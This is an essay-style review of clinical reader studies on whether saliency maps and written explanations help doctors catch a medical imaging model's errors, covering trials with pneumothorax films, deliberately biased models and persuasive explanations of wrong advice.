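Clinicians need to accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, and a reader study can measure whether maps help them do that. The published results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six, and worsened it in two.

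The studies disagree partly because they measure different things: whether clinicians like an explanation, whether they do better with it when the model is right, and whether they do better with it when the model is wrong. An explanation can succeed on any one of these measures without succeeding on the others.

A single accuracy figure can hide whether an explanation helps readers catch the model's errors. Suppose an explanation only makes readers agree with the model on 5 more films in every 100, whether or not the model is right. If the model is right 90% of the time, readers gain 4.5 correct answers and lose 0.5, so their accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. If it is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change. Any explanation that persuades readers will therefore look helpful in a study where the model is usually right, even though they now catch fewer of its errors.

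Satisfaction is the easiest of the three to obtain. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. In one of the seven, 70% of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. The five doctors who assessed explanations of hip fractures also rated them highly. But more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. The scoping review notes that explanations of incorrect advice sometimes lowered trust, which is the desired effect.

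### Accuracy with and without the map

Wollek and colleagues asked a radiologist with more than ten years' experience and two trainees to look for pneumothorax on 160 chest X-rays, 110 of which showed one. They read each X-ray first with the model's prediction, then again with a map added. Sensitivity, the share of real pneumothoraces they found, rose from 64% to 65%. Specificity, the share of X-rays without one that they correctly cleared, stayed at 84%.

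They also report the results for the films on which the model was right. Subtracting these from the totals gives the results for the films on which it was wrong:

| Films | Correct readings before the map | Correct readings after the map |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, and the model found it | 162 of 210 | 165 of 210 |
| Pneumothorax, but the model missed it | 49 of 120 | 51 of 120 |
| No pneumothorax, and the model agreed | 56 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
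| No pneumothorax, but the model reported one | 70 of 90 | 70 of 90 |

The maps made almost no difference in any row. The five extra detections among 330 readings could easily be due to chance or to looking at the film a second time, since no group got a second look without a map. The model's prediction probably mattered more. Readers found 77% of the pneumothoraces that the model had detected and 41% of those it had missed, although the missed ones may also have been harder to see.

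The readers' ratings suggest more benefit than this. They rated 47% of the attention-based maps and 39% of the Grad-CAM maps useful. When the model had correctly found a pneumothorax, they rated even artificial maps made from its true outline useful only 63% of the time, so showing the exact location isn't always enough to make a map useful to a radiologist.

A study of brain MRI had a similar result. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans and were right 82.5% of the time by themselves, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Only the gain from adding the prediction was statistically significant. The review rated only eight of about 50 studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

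### Biased models with honest maps

A fair trial of whether maps help people catch errors must use a model that is wrong for a reason the map shows. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes such a trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians saw image explanations with the predictions.

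| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0%. The biased model made performance much worse, and the explanations recovered about a fifth of the loss. That recovery could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Maps may still have a moderate benefit, but the trial rules them out as a reliable way to prevent the errors a biased model causes.

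This result is so discouraging because the maps weren't misleading and plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A developer who saw those highlights on many films would have known that something was wrong. The clinicians had the same information but mostly failed to use it. Perhaps they didn't look closely, or didn't know that a highlight over bone was a reason to doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Training clinicians, as Cinà and colleagues propose, would help more if the second is correct.

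### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

A model's errors should be even harder to catch when the map looks right. One experiment came close to testing this, with 220 US physicians, 132 in radiology and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's. Expert radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, including those for the wrong advice.

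When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were correct 92.8% of the time and those shown typical films 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. So when the advice was wrong, roughly three-quarters of final diagnoses were also wrong with either explanation. No group worked without an explanation, so the study could not measure how many of these errors the explanations caused.

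Boxes would still do better overall than typical films unless the model was wrong more than 75% of the time, since on average they gained 7.5 points on right advice and lost 2.5 on wrong advice. But the physicians with boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, which looks more like trust than careful checking. They seem not to have noticed the effect, since the type of explanation made no significant difference to how useful they found the advice.

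*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) more thoroughly separated the quality of an explanation from the correctness of the answer. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 films with a model that was right on 70% of them. Twenty films came with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with an explanatory sentence, and 20 with both. Three radiologists scored how much correct information each explanation contained, so the study could compare good and bad explanations of both right and wrong answers.

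The participants liked the sentences best and the maps least. They guessed that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with sentences, although the same classifier produced every prediction. Across all the films, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the model was wrong, participants who saw only a sentence were 7.3% less accurate than those who saw a sentence and a map, and 6.2% less accurate than those who saw only a map. With a good sentence, they were 10.1% more likely to accept the wrong answer than with no explanation.

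That is perhaps to be expected, because the software predicted a finding first and then generated text to go with it, so even a wrong prediction came with a fluent argument in its favour. A map is less persuasive, and its vagueness may protect the reader from being talked into a wrong finding.

However, participants' accuracy fell by 4.9% when a good map came with a wrong answer or a poor map came with a right one, and they would have done better without the map. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the answer, a sentence and map together raised accuracy by 6.3% compared with no explanation. This is the best experimental support so far for Oakden-Rayner's case for showing both, and it comes from a test of accuracy rather than satisfaction. The differences are modest, though, and Kayser and colleagues tested many of them.

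Clinicians can't tell when a good map accompanies a wrong answer, so whether maps help overall depends on how often a particular model produces that combination. Kayser and colleagues chose their films to cover the whole range of explanation quality, so the proportions in their study won't match those of a real product. Harrison.Rad 1.5 put the map in the right place for most of its wrong answers on one set of chest X-rays, which is discouraging early evidence.

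Experience may offer only limited protection against a model's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers were slightly more accurate than students whether the AI feedback was right or wrong, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants used their own devices instead of clinical screens, which probably made everyone less accurate.

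Whether a map helps also depends on the kind of error. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about software that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them spot mistakes about individual lesions, but not mistakes in how the software combined the lesions into a stage. A highlighted region can help a radiologist check whether something is a tumour, but may be little use for checking whether it makes the cancer stage III.

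### What radiologists are now told to do

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (August 2026), a review for practising radiologists, Aktas, Durak and colleagues describe explanations as a "tool for oversight, not proof that a model's prediction is correct". Their main advice is that radiologists should confirm a finding independently even when the heatmap is correctly placed. They consider a plausible but unfaithful map more worrying than one that exposes a shortcut, because nobody can tell by looking that it is unfaithful.

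When two kinds of map disagree, such as when one highlights a mass and the other highlights the edge of the film, they warn against choosing the one that fits the radiologist's own impression. They recommend checking the validation data, reporting the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and making a judgement without deferring to either map. However, radiologists may find little validation data to check. Aktas and colleagues cite a survey of 179 radiology studies that used explanations, and only one of those studies formally measured the quality of its explanations.

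They also tell radiologists to treat a highlight on a label or artefact as a warning sign, however accurate the model is overall. This advice is sound and takes little effort to follow. But the clinicians in the trial of biased models were shown such highlights and still followed the model, so the advice may not be enough. Sending suspicious maps to someone who can collect them and test the model, as Aktas and colleagues also suggest, seems more likely to work.

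Confirming a finding independently is also harder than it sounds. The 220 physicians had to open each film before they saw the advice, and most still reached the wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. Writing down a diagnosis before seeing the advice might make them harder to sway, because any change of mind would then be on record.
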